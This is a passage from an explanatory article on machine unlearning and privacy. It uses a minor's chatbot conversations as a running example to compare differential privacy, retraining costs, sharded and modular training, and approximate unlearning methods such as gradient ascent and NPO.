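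Google tested about a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but detected some in every other Gemma model it tested. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which was trained without differential privacy, and the much older GPT-2. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
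|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy, AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy, science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as unprotected models from five years earlier. Privacy protection may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training data and recipe. Still, few companies would accept that much loss in performance in their main chatbot. Protecting only the post-training stage might be more practical, since companies are most likely to use their users' chats at that stage. But *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information* found that differential privacy in fine-tuning was unstable and often made the model worse.

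A company also has to choose this protection before it trains the model. Adding noise in a later round of fine-tuning protects only the data used in that round and does not erase what the model has already memorised.

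## Retraining without the data

A company that trained its chatbot without such protection can still remove the girl's chats by retraining the model without them. The training data outside the forget set is called the retain set. If the company starts from random weights and trains only on the retain set, her chats have no influence on the resulting model.

### Exact unlearning

Researchers judge every other method of removal against retraining. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require that a model from which data has been removed be indistinguishable from one that never trained on it. Let *D* be all the training data, *F* the forget set and *R* the retain set. A training method *A* turns a dataset into a model, and a removal method *U* turns the trained model *A*(*D*) into a new one. *U* achieves exact unlearning if, for every set *S* of possible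 models,

Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *R*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*A*(*R*) ∈ *S*]

The definition compares probabilities because training is partly random. The program starts from random weights and shuffles the data, and chips that work in parallel don't always finish in the same order. Two runs on the same data therefore give different weights, so different weights don't prove that the data was different.

Marino and colleagues use a looser version, in which the two probabilities may differ within limits set by the *ε* and *δ* of differential privacy. Unlearning is exact if *ε* and *δ* are both zero and approximate otherwise. A company can't bring both to zero by training with differential privacy from the start, because a model that no example could influence would learn nothing.

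Retraining meets the definition automatically because it runs *A* on *R*. As Liu puts it, "the algorithm is the proof". If the training program never reads a chat, nobody has to measure whether the model kept any of it, which is an advantage because the tests for a single person's chats are weak.

Even so, "the model without her chats" can mean more than one thing. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) removed the same records from a small model's training data in three ways: replacing them with blanks, leaving their batches smaller, and repacking the remaining records into new batches. In all four tests, smaller or repacked batches produced different weights than blanks did. The removed records contributed to none of these runs, so any of the three methods would be enough for the girl, but a company that promises an exact result should specify the method.

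### What retraining misses

Retraining removes only the data the company has listed. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, the age classifier missed 100,000 minors. Their chats would stay in the retain set, and the new model would learn from them just as the old one did. If the company identified half of these minors a year later, it would have to retrain again.

The removed chats can also influence the new chatbot indirectly if the company reuses the old reward model or old synthetic text, or if engineers let the old chatbot grade the new one's answers.

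To avoid this, the company has to retrain the reward model first, then replace the synthetic text with text from an unaffected model, retrain the chatbot, and finally distil the phone model again. It can't do much about answers from the old chatbot that users have posted online, which may end up in the next collection of web text.

Exact unlearning also doesn't remove facts about a user that appear in other users' records. If an older cousin told the chatbot about the girl's epilepsy, that chat stays in the retain set, and the retrained model could learn about her illness from it.

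### The cost of a full run

A common approximation for the computing needed to train a model is 6*NT* operations, where *N* is the number of weights (also called parameters) and *T* the number of training tokens. For each token, the program performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to change the weights. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore takes

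6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Companies train models on chips called GPUs. If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 4.2 million GPU-hours, or 17 days on 10,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two mid-October 2026 prices for renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. An index of actual transactions put the price at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The run would cost about $11.4 million at the transaction price and $14.7 million at the advertised one.

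The approximation is reasonably close to a real run. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens using 512 H100s for three days, or about 36,900 GPU-hours. The formula gives 29,200, about a fifth too low. At their speed, the larger run would take 5.3 million GPU-hours and cost about $14 million.

These figures leave out failed runs and staff, and a company that owns its chips has different costs. The size of the model affects the cost much more. Training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as many tokens costs a hundred times as much, or more than $1 billion.

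A large AI company could afford to spend $11 million on retraining once, but not every time a parent wrote. Retraining for one letter a week would cost about $590 million a year, and two more letters would arrive before each run finished. Hutson, the privacy lawyer who co-wrote *Forget Me Not?*, says on a University of Washington School of Law podcast that companies are very unlikely to discard a whole model because one person wants their data deleted.

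### Returning to a checkpoint

If the company used chats only in post-training, it can avoid most of this cost by going back to the checkpoint from the end of pre-training, which her chats never affected, and repeating post-training without them. If post-training covers 100 billion tokens, the formula gives about 42,000 GPU-hours, or $114,000, a hundredth of the cost of the full run.

The real cost would probably be several times higher, because in reinforcement learning the chatbot has to write many answers, and GPUs generate text less efficiently than they train on existing text. The saving is also smaller for developers that use much of their computing for reinforcement learning.

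Shi and colleagues report that OLMo 2's developers trained the 7-billion-weight version on 4 trillion tokens, then continued from that checkpoint with three runs of 50 billion tokens each. If unwanted data had entered only in those later runs, repeating them would take less than 4% of the total computing.

Storing a checkpoint costs almost nothing by comparison. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes. Amazon charged $0.023 per gigabyte a month in 2019, according to Bourtoule and colleagues, so storing the weights would have cost less than $5 a month.

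A checkpoint from the middle of a training stage usually saves much less, because one person's chats tend to be scattered through the data. If *m* unwanted examples are at random positions, the company has to repeat about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the run on average, even if it has a checkpoint from just before the earliest one. That is 50% for one example, 95% for 20 and 99% for the girl's 140 conversations. In the earlier example, run A reached step 3,400 before using any of her rows, which would be unusually lucky.

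Abdullah X tested a way to repeat part of a training run exactly. During training, the program logs which examples went into each batch, along with the random seed and the step size. To remove some examples, it loads the last checkpoint saved before any of them was used, then replays the rest of the log with blanks in their place. In a test that removed a random 5% of the examples from a 2.8-billion-weight model's training, the replay produced exactly the same weights as a separate run without those examples. The log took up only 4 megabytes.

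The replay took almost as long as the original run (3,136 seconds compared with 3,183) because the removed examples were spread over the whole run. In a smaller model, removing 1% of the examples from late in the run meant repeating only 41% of it. Each test used a single GPU, and a run on thousands of GPUs is much harder to repeat exactly.

These results count against Wei and colleagues' suggestion to put sensitive data early in training, because removing early chats means repeating nearly the whole run. A company that expects removal requests should probably put chats last. The model will memorise more of them, but the company will only have to repeat the end of the run to remove them.

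### Costs besides computing

The company has to repeat its safety tests on a retrained chatbot, because it can't assume that the new model will refuse the same dangerous requests as the old one. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) retrained a 7-billion-weight model on new data for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, once with post-training alone and once with an extra stage before it, called mid-training. The extra stage raised the average score from 47.8 to 50.5 but lowered the safety score from 92.8 to 90.4.

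Retraining will change other behaviour too. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved for a simple type of model that training on the same two datasets in the opposite order gives different weights. Keeping the original order helps, but some answers will still differ. A business's software may stop working if it relies on answers in a particular format.

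Customers who have fine-tuned the old chatbot have a bigger problem. Their versions started from its weights, so they also carry the influence of the girl's chats. These customers have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new model, and some may no longer have the data they used. All this could take much longer than the 17 days of computing.

A company may also have used minors' chats to train classifiers that help protect children by recognising grooming, thoughts of self-harm or users who are probably under age. Teenagers may describe grooming and self-harm differently from adults, so classifiers retrained without their chats could miss more cases. The company could replace the chats with data from families who have given valid consent, or with examples written by child-protection experts. It should compare the new classifiers with the old ones before switching.

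Retraining can reveal whose data the company removed. An attacker who can query both the old model and the new one can compare their answers. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy (2020)* demonstrated such an attack on models retrained from scratch. The risk is probably smaller if the company removes many people's data at once and withdraws the old model promptly.

### Now or with the next model

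Handling removal requests in batches, as Liu proposes, makes retraining much cheaper per person. A full run costs $11.4 million even if it removes only one girl's chats. If it removes the chats of 300,000 children, that is about $38 per child. If the company was already going to train a new model, the extra cost is close to zero.

When a company removes data only at scheduled retrainings, the old model stays in use until the next one. With one retraining a year and requests arriving evenly, people wait six months on average. Retraining every three months cuts the average wait to six weeks but costs four times as much. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", but a company that sets its own retraining schedule has little reason to hurry.

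The next model may not solve the problem either. Developers sometimes build a new version by continuing to train the old one, so the girl's chats still influence the new version even if her data is no longer in the dataset. Business customers may also keep using the old version for months after the new one comes out, and a company that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

How long a company can reasonably wait to retrain depends mostly on the stage at which it used the chats. If it used them only in post-training, repeating that stage every month would cost about $1.4 million a year in computing. Testing might justify a delay of some weeks, but the computing cost would hardly justify waiting a year.

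If one girl's chats went into pre-training, waiting for the next planned model seems acceptable, as long as the present model can't reproduce anything private about her. The company should give her mother a date and start the new model from weights her chats never affected. If the chatbot can reveal her epilepsy, the company needs to block those answers immediately and has a much weaker case for waiting. That case is also weaker if the chats came from hundreds of thousands of children, because the harm is greater and retraining costs little per child.

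### Separate models for separate shards

In 2019 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make retraining cheaper by dividing up the data in advance. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. The company divides the training data into shards, so that each example is in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and passes no information between the models.
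3. It divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
5. To remove an example, it finds the right shard, returns to the checkpoint from before the example's slice, and retrains only that shard's model.

If implemented correctly, this removes the example exactly, because the models for the other shards never used it. The table compares the original results, which used 20 shards of 50 slices each, with retraining one model on all the data.

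| Task | Examples removed | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shoppers by their purchases | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Reading house numbers in photos | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Sorting photos into 1,000 categories | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The method did badly on the hardest task because each model had too few examples of each category. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from a model already trained on public photos and split only the new data into ten shards, accuracy fell much less, by about 4 percentage points. A chatbot trained on public text before chats is in a similar position.

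SISA saves computing only if most shards are unaffected. If a company removes *k* randomly placed records from *n* shards, it has to retrain on average a share of

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ

of the shards' models. With 100 shards, removing 10 records affects about 10% of them, and removing 1,000 affects nearly all. The girl's 140 conversations alone would affect about 75 shards if the company scattered them. It should therefore keep each user's conversations together, so that one user affects only one shard.

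Even then, removing 1,000 children's data would affect nearly every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues expected removal requests for only about one data point in a million, based on Google's experience with requests to remove search results. Children might hold several percent of a chatbot's accounts.

The company can improve on random assignment by putting accounts of uncertain age in their own shard. Most of the users who later turn out to be ineligible should then be in that shard. The table shows how many of 100 shards the company has to retrain on average, depending on how many of the removed accounts it had marked as uncertain.

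| Accounts removed | Random assignment | 90% in the uncertain shard | 99% in the uncertain shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 63 | 11 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 64 | 11 |

The benefit of putting users of uncertain age in one shard depends heavily on how accurate the age classifier is. If it misses 100 of 1,000 ineligible users, their accounts are scattered over the other shards and affect most of them. But the company can still switch off the uncertain-age shard's model as soon as a problem appears and retrain it later.

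Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with users from three imaginary countries, where people asked for removal at different rates. Grouping the data by likelihood of removal reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They also warned that this grouping could make predictions less fair to the groups most likely to ask for removal. A chatbot company may find it simpler to leave the most doubtful accounts out of training and use the special shard for borderline cases.

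The original form of SISA is poorly suited to large chatbots. With 100 shards, each model would train on only 1% of the data, and the company would have to run 100 models for every answer. Liu notes that large models benefit from training on more data, which is an argument against splitting it so finely, but suggests that newer ways of merging models might make SISA worth revisiting.

### Adapters and modular models

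An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the main model unchanged. If the company trains the main model without chats and uses them only to train an adapter, it can remove the effect of all the chats by deleting the adapter. It can also train separate adapters for different groups of users. If each adapter has 100 million weights, 100 adapters take up 20 gigabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for 100 copies of a model with 100 billion weights.

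Researchers have developed several variants. S3T keeps different parts of the data in a sequence of such components, while LMEraser divides private data among separately trained prompts, as Abdullah X describes. Both reduce retraining, but each component learns only from its own part of the data.

FlexOlmo applies the same idea to larger parts of a model. It is a mixture of experts, a model whose layers contain several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that selects which experts to use for each token. Developers normally train all the experts together, but Shi and colleagues trained each one on its own dataset, alongside a frozen copy of a model trained on public data. The experts thus learned to work with the public model and, through it, with each other. To remove a dataset, the operator drops its expert and the matching row of the router, without retraining.

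Dropping FlexOlmo's news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on other tasks. The FlexOlmo paper also tried to extract training text by giving models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents. A model further trained on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert 0.7%, and a public model that had never trained on the data 0.1%.

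An optional step, tuning the router, weakens the guarantee. Data owners can pick out public documents that resemble their private data, and the developers then use these to adjust the router for all the experts together. A trace of the private data could influence the router through this choice of documents. For exact removal, the company would have to repeat the tuning or leave it out.

FlexOlmo's method doesn't work well for post-training, where companies are most likely to use chats. Morrison and colleagues found that an expert for tool use scored 20.3 if all the layers it shared with other experts stayed frozen, but 46.4 if training could change some of them. Their system, BAR, therefore lets each expert's training change some shared layers and then averages those layers across experts, so dropping an expert leaves some influence of its data in the averaged layers.

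The company could still remove the data exactly if it kept each expert's version of the shared layers. It would average those versions again without the dropped expert's and retrain the router, which needs only 5% of the fine-tuning data. But BAR also mixes general conversation data into every expert's training. If the girl's chats were in that general data, the company would have to retrain all the experts.

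The table compares both systems with ordinary training. The two studies used different tests, so a FlexOlmo score can't be compared with a BAR score.

| Study | Model | Average score | To remove one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo | FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | Drop its expert |
| FlexOlmo | FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 | Drop its expert and repeat the tuning |
| FlexOlmo | Ordinary mixture of experts, same computing | 46.3 | Retrain on all remaining data |
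| FlexOlmo | Ordinary mixture of experts, twice the computing | 51.5 | Retrain on all remaining data |
| BAR | BAR | 49.1 | Drop its expert, average again, retrain the router |
| BAR | Ordinary model, post-training only | 47.8 | Repeat post-training |
| BAR | Ordinary model, mid-training and post-training | 50.5 | Repeat both stages |

Modular models score a few points lower on average than the best ordinary model, but the gap is larger on some tasks. BAR scored 38.7 on chat, compared with 43.2 for the fully retrained model, and 49.9 on code, compared with 59.6. It did better on safety, with 94.0 against 90.4. Modular models are also larger and take more compute to run. FlexOlmo with eight experts has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token, while the public model it was built from has 7 billion.

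*EMO (2026)* attributes part of the performance loss to dividing the data into fixed subject areas. EMO instead lets groups of experts form during training and performs as well as an ordinary mixture of experts. But this flexible grouping probably makes it less useful for removing data, because the same expert can learn from both children's and adults' chats.

A chatbot company could train separate experts on chats from verified adults, teenagers with their parents' permission, and users of uncertain age. If many users in the uncertain group turned out to be ineligible, it could drop that expert. To remove one girl's chats, it could retrain the expert on the rest of her group's chats. Retraining an expert of FlexOlmo's size on 50 billion tokens would take roughly 2,400 GPU-hours and cost about $6,500. Neither study used private chats, so it is unclear how well this division would work.

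Separate experts do not help with a chatbot that has already trained on the girl's chats, because the company has to choose this structure before training.

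## Unlearning without full retraining

If the girl's chats went into one model along with everyone else's, the company can still try to reduce their effect by changing the model's existing weights. This is called approximate unlearning, and it aims for a model that resembles one trained without the forget set. For one user, it takes far less compute than retraining. But because the existing weights were trained on her chats, the company can't be sure that the chats' influence is gone.

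### The basic procedure

An unlearning program starts with the trained model, the forget set and usually a sample of the retain set. It changes the weights in small steps until it meets a stopping rule, then outputs the new weights.

At 500 tokens each, the girl's 140 conversations contain 70,000 tokens. Ten passes over them with a 100-billion-weight model would take about 18 minutes of GPU time and cost 80 cents, by the formula used for a full training run, compared with $11.4 million for retraining. The savings shrink as the forget set grows. Ten passes over the chats of 300,000 children like her would cost about $240,000. The same formula gives $114,000 for repeating post-training, though the real cost is probably higher. If the company used the chats only in post-training, unlearning a large group's chats might therefore save little or nothing compared with repeating that stage.

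The program also has to stop at the right time. If it stops too early, the model still predicts the girl's sentences better than a model that had never seen them. If it stops too late, the model predicts them worse, and Marino and colleagues warn that this can also reveal that her chats were in the training data.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran most of the methods it tested for up to ten passes, but stopped as soon as the model performed worse on the retain set than a retrained model did. A company that needs unlearning won't have a retrained model to compare against. It could instead stop when the model predicts the girl's chats about as well as similar chats the model never trained on. But those would have to be other children's chats, which the company may have no right to keep.

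### Gradient ascent

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It adds *η*∇*L* to the weights instead of subtracting it, where *L* is the error on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting the girl's chats. If training on a chat moved the weights in one direction, moving them back should roughly undo the training.

The reversal is only approximate because later examples have changed the weights, and therefore the gradient. A bigger problem is that the error this method increases has no upper limit. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.7. At 0.001 it is 6.9, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. In a simple classifier, the size of each update is proportional to one minus this probability, so the largest updates are for text the model has already forgotten.

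As a result, the model quickly loses its general abilities and writes gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their test with the smallest forget set, forgetting was best after six steps and then became drastically worse. They found no pattern that a developer could use to predict when to stop.

A common remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. The program then minimises *L*(retain) − *λL*(forget), where *λ* sets the relative weight of forgetting. Another version penalises any change in the model's predictions on retained text. Both slow the damage, but they mainly protect abilities that the retained sample exercises. Forgetting and retaining also conflict when the texts are alike. If the girl and an adult both asked how to add fractions, the program makes one answer less likely and the other more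 likely, although the two are nearly the same.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to prevent this collapse. Let *p* be the probability that the current model gives to a text in the forget set, and *p*₀ the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

(2/*β*) log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*)

where *β* is a positive number that the developer chooses. The steps are the same as in gradient ascent, except that the program multiplies each one by

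2*p*^*β* / (*p*^*β* + *p*₀^*β*)

This factor is 1 at the start, when *p* equals *p*₀, and shrinks as the model forgets the text, so the pushes weaken. With *β* = 0.1, it falls to 0.18 when the text has become 10¹⁰ times less likely, and to 0.02 at 10²⁰ times. A modest drop in each token's probability can make a long text this much less likely, because the text's probability is the product of its token probabilities. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

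NPO still trains the model to make the text as unlikely as possible, whereas a retrained model would give it an ordinary probability. When NPO is combined with training on the retain set, the model tends to produce fluent answers with the wrong facts. That is harmless for an invented author, but it creates a new problem if a chatbot says a real girl has diabetes instead of epilepsy. NPO may also remove less than gradient ascent, which *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found had a stronger effect on the targeted data.

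### Influence functions and internal representations

Influence functions, which researchers use to estimate how much a training example mattered, can also estimate what the weights would have been without it. If the model trained on *n* examples, the update is

*w*′ ≈ *w* + (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∑*g*

where the sum adds up the gradients *g* of the examples in the forget set, and *H* is again the table that describes how the gradients change with the weights. In a fully trained model, the pulls of all the examples cancel out. Without the girl's chats, the remaining pulls no longer balance, and the formula estimates where the weights would settle. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ makes the step smaller in directions where other examples hold the weights firmly in place, so in principle this method does less damage than gradient ascent.

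*Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) explains that the formula comes from a first-order Taylor expansion around weights that minimise the error. It is therefore reliable only for small changes, and it assumes that training has reached a minimum, although developers usually stop training a large language model before then. Removing one girl's chats might be a small change, but removing the chats of 300,000 children probably isn't. For language models, *SIMU* (2025) identifies the two main obstacles as the computation needed to invert the huge table *H* and the inaccuracy of the available shortcuts. A poor estimate can disturb unrelated abilities and still leave traces of the chats.

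Other methods target the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes a text. One of these, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to produce scrambled activations for the forget set, so that later layers can't process it properly, while keeping activations for other text nearly unchanged. RMU works best when the forget set covers a distinct subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. Children's homework questions produce much the same activations as adults' questions on the same subjects, so RMU might make the model's responses to both worse.

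Unlearning can also make a model worse at using forgotten facts when a user supplies them in the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading methods and found this effect in all of them. If the girl's mother later pasted in her daughter's medication plan and asked for a timetable, the chatbot might handle the request badly. The researchers almost completely restored the models' ability to use such facts by adding a term for it to the training objective.

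### Removing influence and suppressing output

Researchers disagree about which of these methods remove anything. *SoK* (2025) classifies them by intended effect, so it counts gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU as a way of controlling behaviour that leaves internal traces. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) also classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, because lowering the probability of an answer doesn't make the model equivalent to a retrained one. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that aim at this equivalence for a precisely defined forget set.

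Their standard fits the girl's case better. Her mother is asking for the chats to stop having an effect, so the company's intentions matter less than how close its model comes to one that was never trained on the chats.

Refusal training and output filters are forms of suppression, since neither removes information about the girl from the model's weights. Hutson and colleagues regard both as ways to reduce the risk of disclosure, not as deletion.

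Suppression can require the company to keep the data it promised to remove. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each draft answer against a store of removal targets and rewrites the answer if it leaks any of them. The system can take on new requests without further training, which is useful for a company that receives thousands. But to suppress information about the girl's epilepsy, the company would have to keep an entry about it in the store.

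*UCD* (2025) trains two small helper models, one on the forget set and one on retained data, and uses the difference between them to correct the main model's predictions. In this case, the company would have to train a new model on only children's chats, which would be hard to justify when it had no right to train on them the first time.

### TOFU and MUSE

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions, try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare the result with a model that never trained on them. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models' answers. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. None of the methods Maini and colleagues tried was effective.

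NPO did much better a few months later. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, only NPO methods passed the 0.05 mark when removing 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO with training on the retain set passed while preserving most of the model's abilities. With more weight on the retain set, it passed even at 90%. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 out of a possible 1 for removing 1% of the authors. But that 1% covers only 40 questions, and a test on so few can easily miss a real difference.

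MUSE set a harder task in July 2024. For one of its two tests, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on BBC news articles, then tried to remove 0.8 million tokens of that text. In the first three columns of the table, higher scores mean a closer match to the original text or the correct answer. The last column shows how much each model's result on a membership test differs from a retrained model's, so zero is ideal.

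| Model | Repeats forgotten text | Answers questions on it | Answers questions on retained text | Membership gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% |
| Gradient ascent, training on retained text | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1% |
| Gradient ascent, penalty for changed predictions | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1% |
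| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% |
| NPO, training on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8% |
| NPO, penalty for changed predictions | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8% |

The retrained model still scores 20.8 and 33.1 on articles it never saw, because it can guess some of the words and answers, so a score of zero means the method has overshot. Gradient ascent with training on retained text came close to the retrained model on questions about the forgotten articles, but the model lost half its ability on the retained ones. Plain gradient ascent had the smallest membership gap but left the model useless.

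The methods also damaged the models' abilities more when Lee and colleagues increased the forget set to 3.3 million tokens, or when they made four removals one after another. At 70,000 tokens per user, 3.3 million tokens would cover about 47 users like the girl. The chats of 300,000 such children would be more than 6,000 times as much.

### Later results

The trade-off persists in newer work. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tested ways to make coding models forget outdated functions. In one test, the original model scored 34.3 for writing outdated functions and 10.7 for writing current ones. Gradient ascent cut these scores to 2.4 and 1.1, so it removed most of the useful knowledge too. A method labelled GD, which usually stands for gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, had the best overall balance of the methods tested, cutting the first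 score to 6.3 and raising the second to 25.0. But these scores measure what the model writes, not its distance from a retrained model. The outdated functions also had obvious replacements for the model to learn, which the girl's divorce story does not.

Model size also limits unlearning. According to *UCD*, the earlier methods it compared needed at least two A100 GPUs for a model with 13 billion weights, and eight of the larger H200s were not enough for one with 70 billion. Big developers have far more hardware than that, but most published evidence still comes from models much smaller than commercial chatbots, using forget sets of books, articles or invented facts.

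Material that a model has supposedly forgotten can also come back. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which a little further training made it reappear, even though the training was not meant to do so. Rewording a question or asking it in another language can often bring the material back too. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) warns that traces can remain in the weights after a model appears to have forgotten something.

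Compression can have the same effect. To save memory, developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits, a process called quantisation. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.431 to 0.427. Rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.4, which erases the change. A company that unlearns the girl's chats in its main chatbot and then compresses it for phones may release a phone model that still retains them. The company has to test every version it releases, and it can't test the models that business customers make by fine-tuning its model themselves.

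### Forgetting a fact and forgetting a user

When the mother asks the company to forget her daughter, she may want the chatbot never to reveal the girl's epilepsy, whoever mentioned it, or she may want the effect of the girl's chats removed. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "unlearning" only for removing a whole concept or behaviour. They call removing the effect of particular examples "untraining", which includes deleting a user's data.

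An example's effect on itself is the probability that the model gets it right after training on it, minus the probability that the model would get it right without training on it. Suppose the model completes one of the girl's fraction problems correctly 99% of the time, whether or not it was trained on her chats. The company then has nothing to remove, and a model that could no longer add fractions would be further from the target. If the model completes a sentence about her tablets 30% of the time when trained on her chats and never otherwise, the company has to remove all 30 percentage points.

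Successful untraining, like retraining, leaves the fact in the model if the model also learned it from someone else's chat. To remove the fact, the company would have to find every text that mentions it and decide how far the removal should extend. "Forget Stephen King", an example from Yoon and colleagues, could refer to his life, his novels or other people's discussions of them. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing everything about a person or thing as much harder than removing particular texts, because facts about different people and things are connected.

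TOFU largely avoids this difficulty because it uses invented authors. The model's only training data about each one is that author's 20 questions, so forgetting the author is nearly the same as forgetting the data. But most of what a real user writes also appears in other people's chats, so a method can do well on TOFU and still be bad at removing that user's data.

Skills that the model learned from the chats are harder to judge. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained on maths solutions without permission. If it can no longer answer those questions but still solves similar ones, it may have kept the main benefit of the training. It should keep that skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would have it too. The girl's chats alone probably taught the chatbot no skill, but the chats of 300,000 children may have taught it how to talk to children.

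### Removing thousands of children's chats

Approximate unlearning is easiest when the forget set is small, complete and different from the rest of the training data. A set of children's chats usually has none of these properties. Unlearning the chats that the age classifier flagged also would not reliably remove the influence of those it missed.

The company could try to remove the general pattern of a child's chat from the chatbot, which Triantafillou and colleagues call unlearning, in the hope of covering children whose chats it failed to identify. But the chatbot might then become worse at understanding children, including teenagers who use it with their parents' permission, and at recognising a child in danger. Untraining only the listed chats is safer, even though it doesn't address the ones the company missed.

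The company would also have no retrained model to compare with. Liu points out that nobody knows exactly how such a model would behave on text it hadn't seen, and several answers may be equally plausible. The company could train two small models, one with the flagged chats and one without, and choose the unlearning method and stopping rule that bring the first closest to the second. It could then use the same settings on its main chatbot, but larger models memorise more, so the settings may not transfer well. Two chatbots trained on the same chats in a different order might also need different corrections.

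New removal requests would keep arriving as parents discovered accounts and the age classifier improved. Some methods formally guarantee that the model will be close to a retrained one, but Liu notes that this guarantee weakens at best with the square root of the number of requests. After 10,000 separate requests, it would be about 100 times weaker even in the best case. Handling requests in batches would help, as it does with retraining.

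### Rare data is harder to remove

Average results can hide failures for unusual users. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with emails from the energy company Enron. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in the emails, while Allentown's, 484, appears once.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and Llama 2 7B on 50,000, then tested removing three different sets, each containing 1% of the emails. The first set was random. The second was the same emails with the rarest area code inserted before training, so that nothing else differed. The third was real emails with the rarest codes. The researchers limited all the unlearning methods to similar amounts of computing, and stopped early if the model's predictions on its training data became clearly worse.

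The table shows how much the results of a membership test on the removed emails differed from those for a retrained model. Zero is ideal, and a negative number means the method overshot.

| Method | GPT-2: random | GPT-2: rare code inserted | GPT-2: real rare codes | Llama 2: random | Llama 2: rare code inserted | Llama 2: real rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
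| Retraining the last layers only | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.057 | 0.246 | 0.185 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 | 0.033 | 0.180 | 0.104 |

SCRUB pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and keeps it close to them on the retain set. Langevin unlearning continues training on the retain set with added noise.

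In most tests, including those on email domains and court judgments, the gap was at least 20% larger for rare data. Much of this difference existed before unlearning, when the GPT-2 gap was 79% larger for real rare codes than for random emails. Models memorise rare details more strongly, and these unlearning methods often fail to correct for this.

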